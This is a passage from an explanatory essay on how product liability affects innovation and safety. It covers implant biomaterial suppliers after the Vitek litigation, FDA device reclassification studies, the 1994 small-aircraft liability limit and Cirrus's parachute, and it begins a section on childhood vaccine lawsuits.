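Once the liability cost reaches 1, no price that an implant maker would pay covers it, and the supplier stops selling to implant makers. The supplier gives up only 0.25 of its total profit of 5,000.25, so it has almost as much reason as before to develop new polymers. The implant makers can no longer develop anything that needs the material, even though nobody in the model has sued them.

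Suppliers could have kept selling and made their customers bear the risk by contract. Some did, but negotiating with many small buyers cost more than the sales were worth, and after Vitek's failure neither side could easily estimate the risk. Large companies also had reason to expect their wealth to attract lawsuits.

Liability had a different effect here than in the worked example of the $3m redesign, because DuPont had nothing to redesign. Teflon was sound in its ordinary uses, and the danger came from Vitek's decision to use it in jaw implants. Liability could influence only whether DuPont sold the material.

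### The fall in implant patents

To measure the effect on inventors, Galasso and Luo examined 46,645 American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. The patent office sorts these into about 2,700 narrow technical classes, such as artificial vocal cords. Galasso and Luo used a text search to identify implant patents, and counted a class as an implant class if at least 80 percent of its patents were for implants. About a tenth of the classes qualified. They excluded the classes for jaw and breast implants, where product failures might have discouraged inventors directly, and compared the remaining implant classes with other medical devices.

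The two groups followed similar trends until 1989. From 1990 on, the average implant class received 0.56 fewer patent applications a year than the 1.54 it would have received if it had kept pace with the others, a drop of 36 percent. The gap was four times as wide in 1995 as in 1990, which is consistent with suppliers leaving the market one after another.

The 36 percent estimate is based on the assumption that, without the lawsuits, implant classes would have gained as many patents as the other classes. But the other classes were larger, so implant classes growing at the same percentage rate would have gained fewer. In the online appendix to the version published in 2022, Galasso and Luo also report two models based on proportional growth, which give falls of about 14 and 27 percent. The smaller estimate is only weakly significant. However, the comparison classes include some implant patents,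 which makes the estimated fall too small. The decline is well supported, but 36 percent is towards the upper end of what the patent data suggest.

Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk class of devices also fell. The preferred estimate is a drop of about 50 percent for implants relative to other devices, excluding two pacemaker categories with unusually many applications.

Implant patenting might have fallen for other reasons, such as patients becoming afraid of implants or implant makers starting to fear lawsuits against themselves. Galasso and Luo tested this by comparing American firms with foreign firms that sold implants in the United States. The foreign firms faced the same patients and courts but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. Their implant patenting fell by only about 0.11 patents per class a year relative to other devices, compared with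 about 0.45 for American firms. American firms held 72 percent of the patents with a recorded owner, which is too small a share to explain a fall four times as large. Hospital records also show no significant drop in operations involving implants. Some firms may have moved their research from implants to other devices, but this accounts for at most 17 percent of the estimated effect.

The caps on malpractice damages had mainly reduced patents of middling importance. The shortage of materials, which made good devices as hard to build as poor ones, also reduced the most important patents. Among the fifth of patents that later inventors cited most, implant patenting fell by about a quarter of the average level.

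Galasso and Luo found no significant change in patenting of the polymers used for implants compared with other chemicals, even in DuPont's own patents. A study of only the companies that were sued would therefore have missed the lawsuits' harm to innovation.

### What the lost devices were worth

Galasso and Luo roughly estimated the value of the missing implants. They used estimates by the economists Matthew Grennan and Ashley Swanson of how much patients, doctors, hospitals and manufacturers gain when one more device becomes available. For hip replacements, the estimated gain was $8,165 per operation. American hospitals recorded 127,000 hip replacements in 1992, so one more hip implant available everywhere would have been worth about $1bn a year.

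They applied the same method to knee implants, pacemakers and cardiac catheters, and estimated that the four categories together lost about eight new devices a year. If the devices had been available at every hospital, they would have been worth $20.3bn a year. Because a typical device is an option at only some hospitals, the estimate falls to $11.9bn, or to $4.1bn if only a fifth of hospitals would have considered each one. The result depends heavily on cardiac catheters, which account for about 70 percent of the total. The estimated gains per operation are based on data from 2009 to 2015, long after the shortage.

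Galasso and Luo do not call the $4.1bn a net loss to society, because the calculation leaves out most of the benefit of avoiding devices that would have failed. By this method, Vitek's jaw implant would have counted as a gain while surgeons were pleased with it. In theory, making suppliers pay when their customers cannot could also keep dangerous products off the market, because suppliers would charge more for their material. Galasso and Luo doubt that this worked well for implants. Polymer companies knew too little about each device to tell careful customers from careless ones, so they stopped selling to both.

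### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

By the mid-1990s device makers were asking Congress to protect their suppliers. The Judiciary Committee reported that it had found no case in which a final court judgment held a materials supplier liable. Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, also said that suppliers feared the cost of defending themselves, which could far exceed their profit from the sales.

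Under the US *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, a supplier of materials or parts is not liable for harm from an implant unless it made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the agreed specifications. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from the lawsuit early, and until the judge rules, the patient's lawyers generally cannot demand its documents or testimony. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer as well. After a final judgment in that case, the court can bring a dismissed supplier back if it finds that the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the harm. If the patient is the one asking, the court must also find that the other defendants probably cannot pay in full. The Act does not cover claims over silicone-gel breast implants.

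Five members of the committee dissented, seeing "no evidence of a shortage" because a register of devices on sale still listed several makers of almost every implant said to be at risk. They also objected that patients would lose the chance to gather evidence against a careless supplier, and suggested that device makers could insure their suppliers instead. The register is good evidence that patients could still get existing implants, but it could not reveal a fall in new designs, which the patent data later showed.

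The Act changed the cost of a lawsuit more than the likely result, since DuPont had won at trial without it. Patients whose implant maker had gone bankrupt still had no solvent company to compensate them.

About a year after the Act passed, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply. The gap in patenting stayed about as wide until the end of the 1990s, began to narrow in 2000 and had closed by 2002. Patenting then stayed near its old level relative to other devices without rising above it, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than postponed.

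Galasso and Luo call the link between the Act and the recovery "only suggestive". Their test of whether implant patenting was higher after the Act than between 1990 and 1998 gives a p-value of 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. American firms recovered more than foreign ones, as expected if materials were becoming available again. But device makers had also spent those years finding new suppliers and substitute materials, and offering suppliers insurance and stronger guarantees. The Act may have sped up the recovery, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of these efforts using the data.

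### When withdrawal is likely

Galasso and Luo think large suppliers of general-purpose inputs are most likely to withdraw from markets where harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms that may go bankrupt. They expect fewer withdrawals in drugs and commercial aviation, where strict federal standards and testing resolve more of the uncertainty about risk in advance. They think withdrawals could easily happen in artificial intelligence and robotics. Lawmakers are now debating how responsible suppliers of general-purpose AI models should be for what their customers build.

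Suppliers can find it hard to predict harm even when specialists have warned of it, as some had about implanting Teflon. A company that sells to thousands of manufacturers cannot study every product they make. A device maker's bankruptcy leaves the supplier as the main defendant able to pay. In 44 percent of the separate lawsuits that Galasso and Luo traced, patients sued DuPont without suing Vitek. Large device makers could offer their suppliers guarantees and insurance that small ones could not. The six companies with the most device patents had the smallest proportional fall in implant patenting, about 18 percent.

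## Medical devices moved from government approval to liability

A medical device's class determines how much testing it needs before sale, and the FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a less demanding class. Some of these moves also removed manufacturers' protection from lawsuits, so researchers can study products that moved from control by a regulator to control by the courts.

### Three classes of device

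Congress created three classes of medical device in 1976, which the Supreme Court describes in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only meet general rules, such as those on labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, may also have to meet performance standards or other special controls. Most need 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to a device already on sale. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval.

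An application for premarket approval usually fills several volumes and includes every known study of the device's safety. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each one. After approval, the manufacturer needs further permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices through the 510(k) process and gave premarket approval to 32.

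Government fees are a small part of the cost of satisfying the FDA, and testing costs far more. For the year from October 2026, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists a fee of $636,732 for a premarket approval application and $28,653 for a 510(k), with a 75 percent discount for small businesses. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, which put the average cost of satisfying the FDA at $24m for clearance and $75m for premarket approval. Clearance also delayed sales by ten months. The companies reported these figures themselves and had an interest in lighter rules.

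### Approval as a shield

In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label warned against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were defective.

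The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994, and the 1976 law bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a verdict for the Riegels would amount to such a requirement. It reasoned that a jury sees the patient injured by a risky design, but not the patients the design has helped. Premarket approval therefore gives manufacturers a strong compliance defence, though patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's rules.

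The majority also read the law as favouring patients who would go without new devices if juries could apply the law of 50 states to every innovation. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but found no evidence in the law's history that Congress thought lawsuits had held back new devices. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, noted that Congress had acted after the failure of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. She doubted that Congress meant to leave people injured by approved devices without compensation.

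Clearance protects manufacturers from lawsuits much less than approval does. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Court refused to let a 510(k) clearance block a lawsuit, because in that process the FDA checks for similarity to an existing device and does not formally review safety. Rogers reports that courts had often treated clearance as a defence before that ruling. Since 2008 some Class II devices have had protection again, mainly those with special controls written for their type, but Class I devices have none.

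Manufacturers appear to have responded to the shield. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones after the Riegel ruling. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which Gentry and McMichael take as a sign that liability had shifted from manufacturers to doctors. The rise in approvals fits Galasso and Luo's model, in which less liability draws firms towards riskier projects, but it does not show whether patients gained from the extra devices. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, argues that the shield is now too broad for the novel devices in the FDA's "breakthrough" programme, because patients injured by these devices will probably get little from the courts.

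### From Class III to Class II

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happened when the FDA moved types of device to a lower class. His estimates have changed between versions of the paper, and the figures here come from the December 2025 version. The first group consists of 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. Manufacturers could then apply for clearance instead of premarket approval.

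The FDA chooses device types to move that it considers relatively safe, so Rogers compared them with three other groups. His preferred group is types with similar earlier patenting that the agency never moved. The second is devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear lenses as a comparison for daily-wear lenses, and the third is types that the agency moved years later. Before the moves, patenting in the 12 types followed the same trend as in the comparison groups. The timing of the moves also seems to have had little to do with new technology. The decision on contact lenses took about ten years because key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

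Each of the 12 device types had been receiving about eight patent applications a year. In the preferred comparison, the move to liability added almost 12 more a year, a rise of about 140 percent. Submissions of new devices to the FDA rose from about one a year to four, or by about 315 percent. Later patents cited the new inventions more often, and the stock market valued them more highly. Submissions jumped at once but patent applications rose gradually, which suggests that firms first brought out products they had held back, or already sold in Europe, and then began new research.

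Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600 percent, but from a very low base. A typical device type went from one such company every 14 years to about one every two years.

The effect on safety is less clear. Rogers concludes that serious harm did not change consistently across the comparison groups. But in his preferred comparison, reports of hospitalisation showed a statistically significant rise of about three a year per device type, from 0.25. The other two comparisons show increases of similar size that are not significant. Heavier use could explain part of the rise, but Rogers could match only three of the 12 types to data on how often doctors used them. With so few types, he cannot rule out a real increase in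 harm.

In his estimate of costs and benefits, Rogers values the extra patented inventions at about $32m a year for each type of device, and the extra harm at about $11m, nearly all of it from one additional death. The harm could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to $24m. He counts a fifth of the inventions' stock-market value as a gain to society and treats the rest as business taken from competitors. Matthew Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, questions that fraction in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of Rogers's paper, and asks how the calculation treats the cost of the research.

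### The dispute over the 1962 drug law

Economists have debated the drawbacks of approval since 1962, when Congress required drug manufacturers, who already had to show that a new drug was safe, to prove that it also worked. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that fewer new drugs reached the market afterwards and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors (2010) argued that approval can help a market grow. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad may distrust all of them, and a regulator that keeps out the worst gives them the confidence to buy, even from an unfamiliar company.

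Rogers's results favour Peltzman on the cost of entry. If approval mainly helped unknown firms win trust, those firms should have gained least from a weaker check, but they gained most. This is a mild test, however, because the devices still needed clearance and doctors had used them for years under the stricter rules, so the confidence that Carpenter describes may already have existed. The results are weak evidence about new kinds of treatment that buyers have no experience with.

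### From Class II to Class I

In 1996 and 1998 the FDA exempted many lower-risk types of Class II device from clearance, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, so that its reviewers could concentrate on riskier products. It chose them largely by their record of deaths and injuries. Their manufacturers no longer had to wait for clearance, but according to Rogers they also lost the defence in court that had come with it.

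Innovation rose less after these moves than after the moves out of Class III. The number of new firms patenting rose by 72 percent. Total patenting rose by about 62 percent, but that estimate is not statistically significant in the preferred comparison, and it nearly disappears when Rogers counts only patents the patent office classifies as medical. In a 2023 brief for the Cato Institute, he reported a tenfold improvement in patent quality after these moves. In the current version, citations rise by 87 percent, which is also not significant in the preferred comparison.

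Prices for procedures using the exempted devices fell 32 percent in Rogers's main estimate, which used a language model to match 15 device types to procedures. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall was less than half as large.

Hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower each year than they would have been without the change, and deaths may have fallen by 40 to 70 percent. The chance that a device type had at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled, from just under 5 percent.

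Fiedler identified a problem with the injury data. The FDA's database began including hospital reports in 1991, distributor and voluntary reports in 1993, and manufacturer reports in 1996, the year of the first exemptions. Before exemption, the exempted device types averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year each, yet the preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77 a year. The estimated fall can exceed the starting number only because reports were rising for the comparison devices. Fiedler warns that similar trends in the early years, when there were hardly any reports, are weak evidence of how the two groups would have compared later.

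Rogers has since added checks that partly answer this. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 expansion did not affect, also fell. Injuries per procedure fell too, for the 15 types where he could calculate them. Product recalls, which the FDA records separately, stayed level with those of the comparison devices for about seven years and then fell to around half the comparison rate. Recall records begin only in 2000, so they cannot show whether the groups were alike before the exemptions. Together, the checks make it likely that safety improved, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

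### Evidence that liability was the cause

If lawsuits made the exempted devices safer, firms that could pay damages should have improved most. Suppose a defect has a one in ten chance of leading to a $50m judgment, and a redesign would halve that chance. The redesign saves a large company $2.5m in expected damages. A company with $2m in assets would go bankrupt and lose only that $2m, so the redesign saves it $0.1m. Steven Shavell described this judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper, and Rogers builds it into his model.

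Rogers divided listed companies into three groups by assets. After the exemptions, the largest became more than 150 percent more likely to file a safety-related patent. The smallest responded less, and serious injuries also fell less among them. The asset data cover only listed companies, so even the "small" firms are larger than many start-ups. Large firms may also differ in other ways, such as having more engineers to assign to safety.

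The second test uses an exemption that left liability roughly unchanged. In 2015 the FDA exempted more than 200 additional Class II device types from clearance, but most of them had no special controls and were already open to lawsuits. Rogers found no significant change in deaths, hospitalisations or recalls. New firms entered in larger numbers than before, and their patenting nearly doubled within two years, compared with a statistically insignificant rise of 14 percent in the two years after the earlier exemptions. If competition or new inventions had caused the earlier improvement in safety, safety should have improved again.

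The faster entry in 2015 also suggests that lawsuits discouraged some firms that lighter regulation would otherwise have attracted in the 1990s. Liability may therefore have made devices safer while somewhat reducing innovation. The comparison is loose because the two sets of exemptions covered different devices and came almost 20 years apart.

The timing of the Lohr ruling is a problem for Rogers's explanation. The Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits generally in 1996, so types that stayed in Class II had also lost much of that protection by the time of the 1998 exemptions. Exempted types may have been only slightly more exposed to lawsuits than the devices that the FDA left alone, unless lower courts were slow to follow the ruling. The two tests make liability the best available explanation for the safety gains, but they do not measure how much each type's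 legal exposure increased.

### Product age and insurance

Rogers also asked when a device is ready for lighter rules. He measured each type's age from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, and compared it with the change in the share of injury reports that were serious. Older types did better, and on average the share stopped rising for types moved out of Class III at about 30 years old and out of Class II at about 63. He argues that by then manufacturers and regulators know how a product fails, so a written standard can replace much of the testing.

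The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, including some that the FDA moved at the industry's request. Among them, ten more years of age was associated with a serious share about five percentage points lower. For moves out of Class II, the difference was only about 0.3 points per ten years. Because that slope is so small, a small error in the data could shift the 63-year threshold by decades.

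More than 80 percent of Class III device types are over 30 years old, and Rogers regards many of them as candidates for lighter rules. Fiedler doubts that the results apply that broadly, because the types that the FDA moved differ greatly from the rest of Class III. None of the devices in Rogers's main comparisons sustains life. Pacemakers are well over 30 years old, but that does not make a faulty one less dangerous.

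Rogers proposes compulsory liability insurance for small firms that could avoid paying damages by going bankrupt. Insurers could then charge more for dangerous designs or require firms to report incidents and take part in recalls. He suggests that regulators could relax the rules first for device types whose makers have credible insurance.

Oil and gas drilling offers some evidence for this. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made drillers post financial guarantees against environmental damage. Some small producers with poor records left the industry, and pollution fell. A similar rule for devices might also drive out some of the small companies that gained most from lighter regulation. It would improve device designs only if insurers based premiums on how dangerous each product was, which they have often failed to do.

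## Small aircraft: the limit on liability passed in 1994

Rogers argued that once a medical device has been on sale for long enough, makers and regulators know how it fails. In 1994 the US Congress acted on a similar idea for small aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act freed manufacturers from most lawsuits over an aircraft once it was 18 years old. General aviation means all civil flying outside the airlines, including private trips, flying lessons, crop spraying and business jet flights. Most general aviation aircraft are propeller planes with a single piston engine.

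### How the industry collapsed

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. A study commissioned by the manufacturers estimated that the industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986. Rodriguez's law review article, *Tort Reform & GARA* (2005), dates a nearly identical rise to 1978–1992, so the size of the increase is more certain than its timing. Rodriguez also reports that sales of piston aircraft fell furthest, from about 14,000 to 555.

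Lawsuits multiplied after California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for products in 1963 and other states followed. Aircraft makers were unusually exposed to lawsuits because their products last so long. Cessna, Beech and Piper, the leading makers of piston aircraft, had been in business since around 1930, and an injured person could sue them over any aircraft they had ever built. Lawyers call this a long tail. One suit against Cessna concerned a 47-year-old aircraft.

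Suits were expensive even when the maker won. Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years and found that federal investigators had not blamed its design or manufacturing for any of them. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim, a total of more than $100m. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) recounts a $4.5m suit against Cessna and its suppliers after a drunk pilot crashed. The suit was settled four years later for $50,000. But the tail of Beech's V-tail Bonanza had a history of failing, usually with fatal results, and the company took more than 25 years to acknowledge the defect.

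Insurers found this risk hard to cover because policies had to pay for accidents involving decades-old aircraft, and court awards were unpredictable. A Lloyd's of London underwriter said that insurers there would readily cover flying accidents but "not the risks of the American legal system". Piper had no outside insurance by 1987. Cessna covered the first $50m of its annual losses itself, and Beech the first $100m.

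Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986 but kept building business jets. Its chief executive called unlimited exposure to litigation the "sole reason" for ending piston production. Beech shut most of its single-engine production lines, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

Cessna built no piston aircraft for eight years but still spent almost $25m a year defending suits over aircraft it had already sold, about as much as it had once spent on research. Stopping production saved it only the cost of future suits over aircraft it would have built. In 1987 the three makers put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each new aircraft, but this figure rises as output falls. Suits costing $100m a year come to $10,000 per aircraft if a firm builds 10,000 a year and $100,000 if it builds 1,000. The high cost per aircraft was therefore partly a result of the collapse in production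 as well as a cause of it.

### Other explanations

GAO consulted six experts, three of them from aviation associations, who rated the price of new aircraft as the biggest cause of the decline. The average price of a single-engine piston aircraft doubled after inflation, from just over $25,000 in 1975 to nearly $112,000 in 1990. Liability accounts for some of that rise. The experts also attributed the decline to recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91, higher fuel and maintenance costs, and the repeal of a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft.

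Manufacturers were also competing with the aircraft they had sold in the 1970s, which could fly for 30 years or more. The new ones offered no important advances in safety or technology. From 1989 to 1992, aircraft that amateurs built from kits outnumbered new factory-built ones on the register of single-engine aircraft.

GAO's experts thought that Americans had also lost interest in flying and taken up pastimes such as boating and skiing. The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994. But personal and instructional flying increased in the mid- and late 1980s, while sales of new aircraft were collapsing. Many people evidently still wanted to fly but did so in older aircraft, so high prices and the glut of used aircraft explain the drop in sales more convincingly than changing tastes do.

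Trial lawyers told Congress that Cessna and Beech had chosen to concentrate on jets, which were earning them about $100m a year. Rodriguez replies that liability was part of the reason for this choice. Professional pilots fly most business jets and have few accidents, so lawsuits take a smaller share of the profit on a jet than on a cheap aircraft that amateurs fly.

A company entering the market in 1986 would have had no liability for old aircraft and could have undercut Cessna, yet Cirrus and Lancair, the best-known newcomers, did not begin factory production until after the early 1990s. Suits over old aircraft cannot explain that delay, but weak demand or fear of suits over new aircraft could.

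### What the Act changed

The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. The 18-year limit runs from the day the maker delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer. A replacement part has its own 18-year limit, so someone injured in a 30-year-old aircraft can still sue the maker of a recently fitted part.

Four exceptions allow suits over older aircraft. People can sue if the maker knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, or withheld required safety information from it. Patients on medical flights and people injured on the ground can also sue. A maker must also honour any written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years. The first exception was used after a 1976 Bell helicopter crashed in 1998, killing four people. A California court let the case proceed because Bell had not told the FAA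 about at least five military crashes involving the same part.

The Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 8. Its supporters argued that the FAA approves every design and requires yearly inspections, so a defect should appear within 18 years. The Act works like a compliance defence that begins late in a product's life. Pilots supported it most strongly, with 92 percent in favour according to AOPA, although they were the people most likely to lose the right to sue. Congress preserved that right for bystanders and for patients being flown for treatment because they had not chosen to give it up. Friends and relatives flying as passengers did lose it, and the Act created no compensation fund like the one for childhood vaccines.

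### Production after 1994

Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and those of piston aircraft rose almost fourfold. Cessna kept its promise to resume production and opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. Its chief executive had predicted that it would build 2,000 piston aircraft a year within about two years, but it built fewer than 900 in 1999, according to Aviation Consumer, a magazine for aircraft owners.

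By 2000 the industry had regained only about 11 percent of the annual shipments it had lost since 1978. Manufacturers worldwide shipped 1,782 piston aeroplanes in 2025 (General Aviation News, 2026), about an eighth of what American firms sold in 1978. Most of the decline therefore persisted after the law changed. However, the Act left makers liable for an aircraft's first 18 years, so the comparison does not show how many aircraft they would have built with no liability.

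GAO's experts credited the Act with much of the recovery in manufacturing, but they also credited the strong economy and new shared-ownership schemes. Those schemes mostly involved business jets, so they cannot explain the revival of piston aircraft. Cessna's return accounts for much of that revival, and the company had publicly tied its return to the Act, so the link between the Act and the revival is fairly convincing.

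The evidence that the Act increased research is weaker. The manufacturers' trade association said that spending on research and development had risen by more than 150 percent since 1994. Aviation Consumer found few executives who could give concrete examples, and some admitted that the economy might be the real reason. It also noted that firms such as Garmin sold satellite navigation equipment before the Act. In 1994 NASA launched a joint programme with industry and universities to develop technology for small aircraft.

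The best example of a product that reached the market because of the Act is Unison Industries' electronic ignition. Unison made magnetos, an old type of engine ignition, and before 1985 it was developing an electronic replacement that would improve engine performance and cut maintenance. It shelved the project because plaintiffs' lawyers might use the new system to argue that the old one was unsound. Medical device makers faced the same problem when they redesigned a product during litigation. After the Act passed, Unison spent $3m on development and $400,000 on equipment to bring electronic ignition to market, and told Congress that it would not have done so without the Act.

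The Act did less to improve aircraft makers' return on a new design. At a 10 percent interest rate, a dollar of damages due in 18 years costs a firm only about 18 cents today. The immediate relief was for old aircraft, which lowered established firms' legal bills whether or not they built anything new. One manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80.

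The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because makers were selling more advanced models. Lawyers could still sue owners, mechanics and airfield businesses, so some of the cost of accidents moved to them. Rodriguez reports that insurance rates for some of these businesses tripled.

### Pilots and owners took more care

The Act also let researchers study how liability affects the people who use a product. If a manufacturer pays part of the cost of an accident, the user has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a precaution costs a pilot $150 and prevents $200 of expected losses. A pilot who bears all the losses will take it, but if the manufacturer would pay half of them, the precaution saves the pilot only $100, which is less than it costs.

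If a manufacturer bears a share *s* of an accident's cost, it gains only *s* of each dollar that its safety work saves, while the user gains 1 − *s* of each dollar that careful flying saves. Any division of the cost therefore weakens at least one side's incentive. A change in the law usually alters both sides' behaviour at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. But a manufacturer can do little to redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so any change in accidents at that age must come mainly from owners and pilots.

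Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used the 1994 limit to estimate that ending manufacturers' liability cut the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The working paper by Helland and Tabarrok (2008) explains the method and estimates a reduction of about 11 percent.

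The working paper combines the FAA's register of aircraft with accident records from 1982 to 2003. About 70 percent of the fleet was already over 18 years old when the Act passed, so the Act immediately limited manufacturers' liability for those aircraft. Helland and Tabarrok compared the change in accidents among them with the change among younger aircraft. They allowed for each aircraft's age, model and year of manufacture, and for trends affecting all aircraft. The normal chance of an accident was 0.74 percent a year, and the Act reduced it by about 0.08 percentage points.

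Helland and Tabarrok then looked only at aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, and found that accidents fell by about 12 percent once each aircraft's manufacturer was no longer liable. When they reran the test as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 15 percent, but it was not statistically significant. Together, the tests support a fall of more than 10 percent, or about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year by Helland and Tabarrok's estimate.

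Pilots and owners seem to have made flying safer partly by cutting back on the riskiest flying. The share of older aircraft still in active use fell by about 5 percent. Night flying, which is much more dangerous and was already uncommon, fell by two thirds. Total hours flown may have fallen too, but the data were too rough to be sure. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Tabarrok reports a notable decline in accidents without a mechanical failure, the kind pilots can do most to prevent.

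Pilots already risked their lives, but losing the right to sue the manufacturer could still make them more careful, because owners and their insurers became more likely to pay for an accident. Some of the drop in accidents came from people flying less, which did not make each flight safer. Helland and Tabarrok's method holds the design of the aircraft fixed, so it cannot show whether the Act made manufacturers less careful with new aircraft.

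The result applies to products whose users control much of the risk. GAO found that pilot error played a part in 80 percent of fatal general aviation accidents between 1994 and 1998, and mechanical failure in 13 percent. A patient with a jaw implant has no comparable way to keep it from breaking up, so removing the manufacturer's liability would not give anyone a stronger reason or ability to prevent the injury. Even in aviation, manufacturers can design aircraft that protect people from pilots' mistakes.

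### The Cirrus parachute

Cirrus, an American manufacturer now under Chinese state ownership, fits its aircraft with a rocket-launched parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. It first tested the system in 1998 and made it standard on its piston models, the SR20 and SR22. In 2025 Cirrus delivered 691 of these models, according to GAMA's *General Aviation Shipment Report 2025 Year-End* (2026), or about 39 percent of the piston aeroplanes delivered worldwide. Shay reports in *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries* that Cirrus delivered 797 aircraft including jets, compared with 639 for Textron Aviation, which owns Cessna and Beech.

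These sales show that an aircraft with a prominent safety feature can sell well, but not how much the feature contributed. Cirrus also offered a newer design with advanced electronics, and buyers could not choose the same aircraft without a parachute at a lower price. SlashGear's *The Genius Safety Feature That Separates Cirrus Aircraft From The Rest* reports that, according to Cirrus, no other manufacturer fits a parachute as standard. Some offer one as an option, but if the parachute alone sold aircraft, more competitors should have copied it by now.

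The parachute also made the aircraft more useful. A Cirrus executive told AOPA that it lets pilots fly in conditions that others avoid in single-engine aircraft, such as night or cloud. Critics worried that pilots who feel safer may take greater risks, and for years the accident record seemed to support them. AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* describes its writer's 2012 review, which put Cirrus's fatal accident rate about a third above the general aviation average.

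Many Cirrus pilots had crashed without using the plane's parachute. The Cirrus owners' association estimated that more than 125 people had died in situations where it would probably have saved them. Cirrus and the association taught pilots to decide in advance when to use the parachute and to praise pilots who used it. Fatal accidents fell from 16 in 2011 to three in 2014, even though the fleet was flying more hours.

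Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson (2017), in *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident*, examined 268 Cirrus accidents from 2001 to 2016. Fourteen percent were fatal when the pilot used the parachute and 39 percent when the pilot did not, about a threefold difference in risk. After adjusting for weather, phase of flight and other factors, they found that the odds of a fatal accident, which are not the same as the risk, were 13 times higher when the pilot did not use the parachute. Pilots who used it also had more experience in Cirrus aircraft, which may explain part of the gap.

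Cirrus brought its parachute to market after Congress had limited manufacturers' liability, whereas manufacturers had offered no important safety advances during the years of heaviest litigation. Cirrus still faced 18 years of liability for each aircraft, so the comparison is between heavier and lighter liability. By November 2026, COPA, the owners' association, had counted 153 successful uses and 309 survivors. Pilots still need training. AVweb's *Did The Parachute Beget Cirrus Hate?* links a later rise in accidents to people who bought used aircraft without learning to fly them properly. Cirrus now offers those buyers free training.

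## Childhood vaccines: no-fault compensation in place of lawsuits

The 1994 aircraft law took away some passengers' right to sue and put nothing in its place. When Congress shielded makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits in 1986, it also set up a fund to pay people whom the vaccines had injured.

### The whooping-cough lawsuits

In the early 1980s American babies received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP. The pertussis part was made of whole killed bacteria, which often caused fever and occasionally convulsions. Some parents believed it had also caused permanent brain damage in their children, and sued.

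*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that suits against three DTP makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, and that the average claim rose from $10.8m to $46.5m, so the 1984 suits claimed about $3.4bn in total. Most claimants lost, but the makers could not count on winning. Lederle, one of the makers, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, according to a later Supreme Court opinion. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986.

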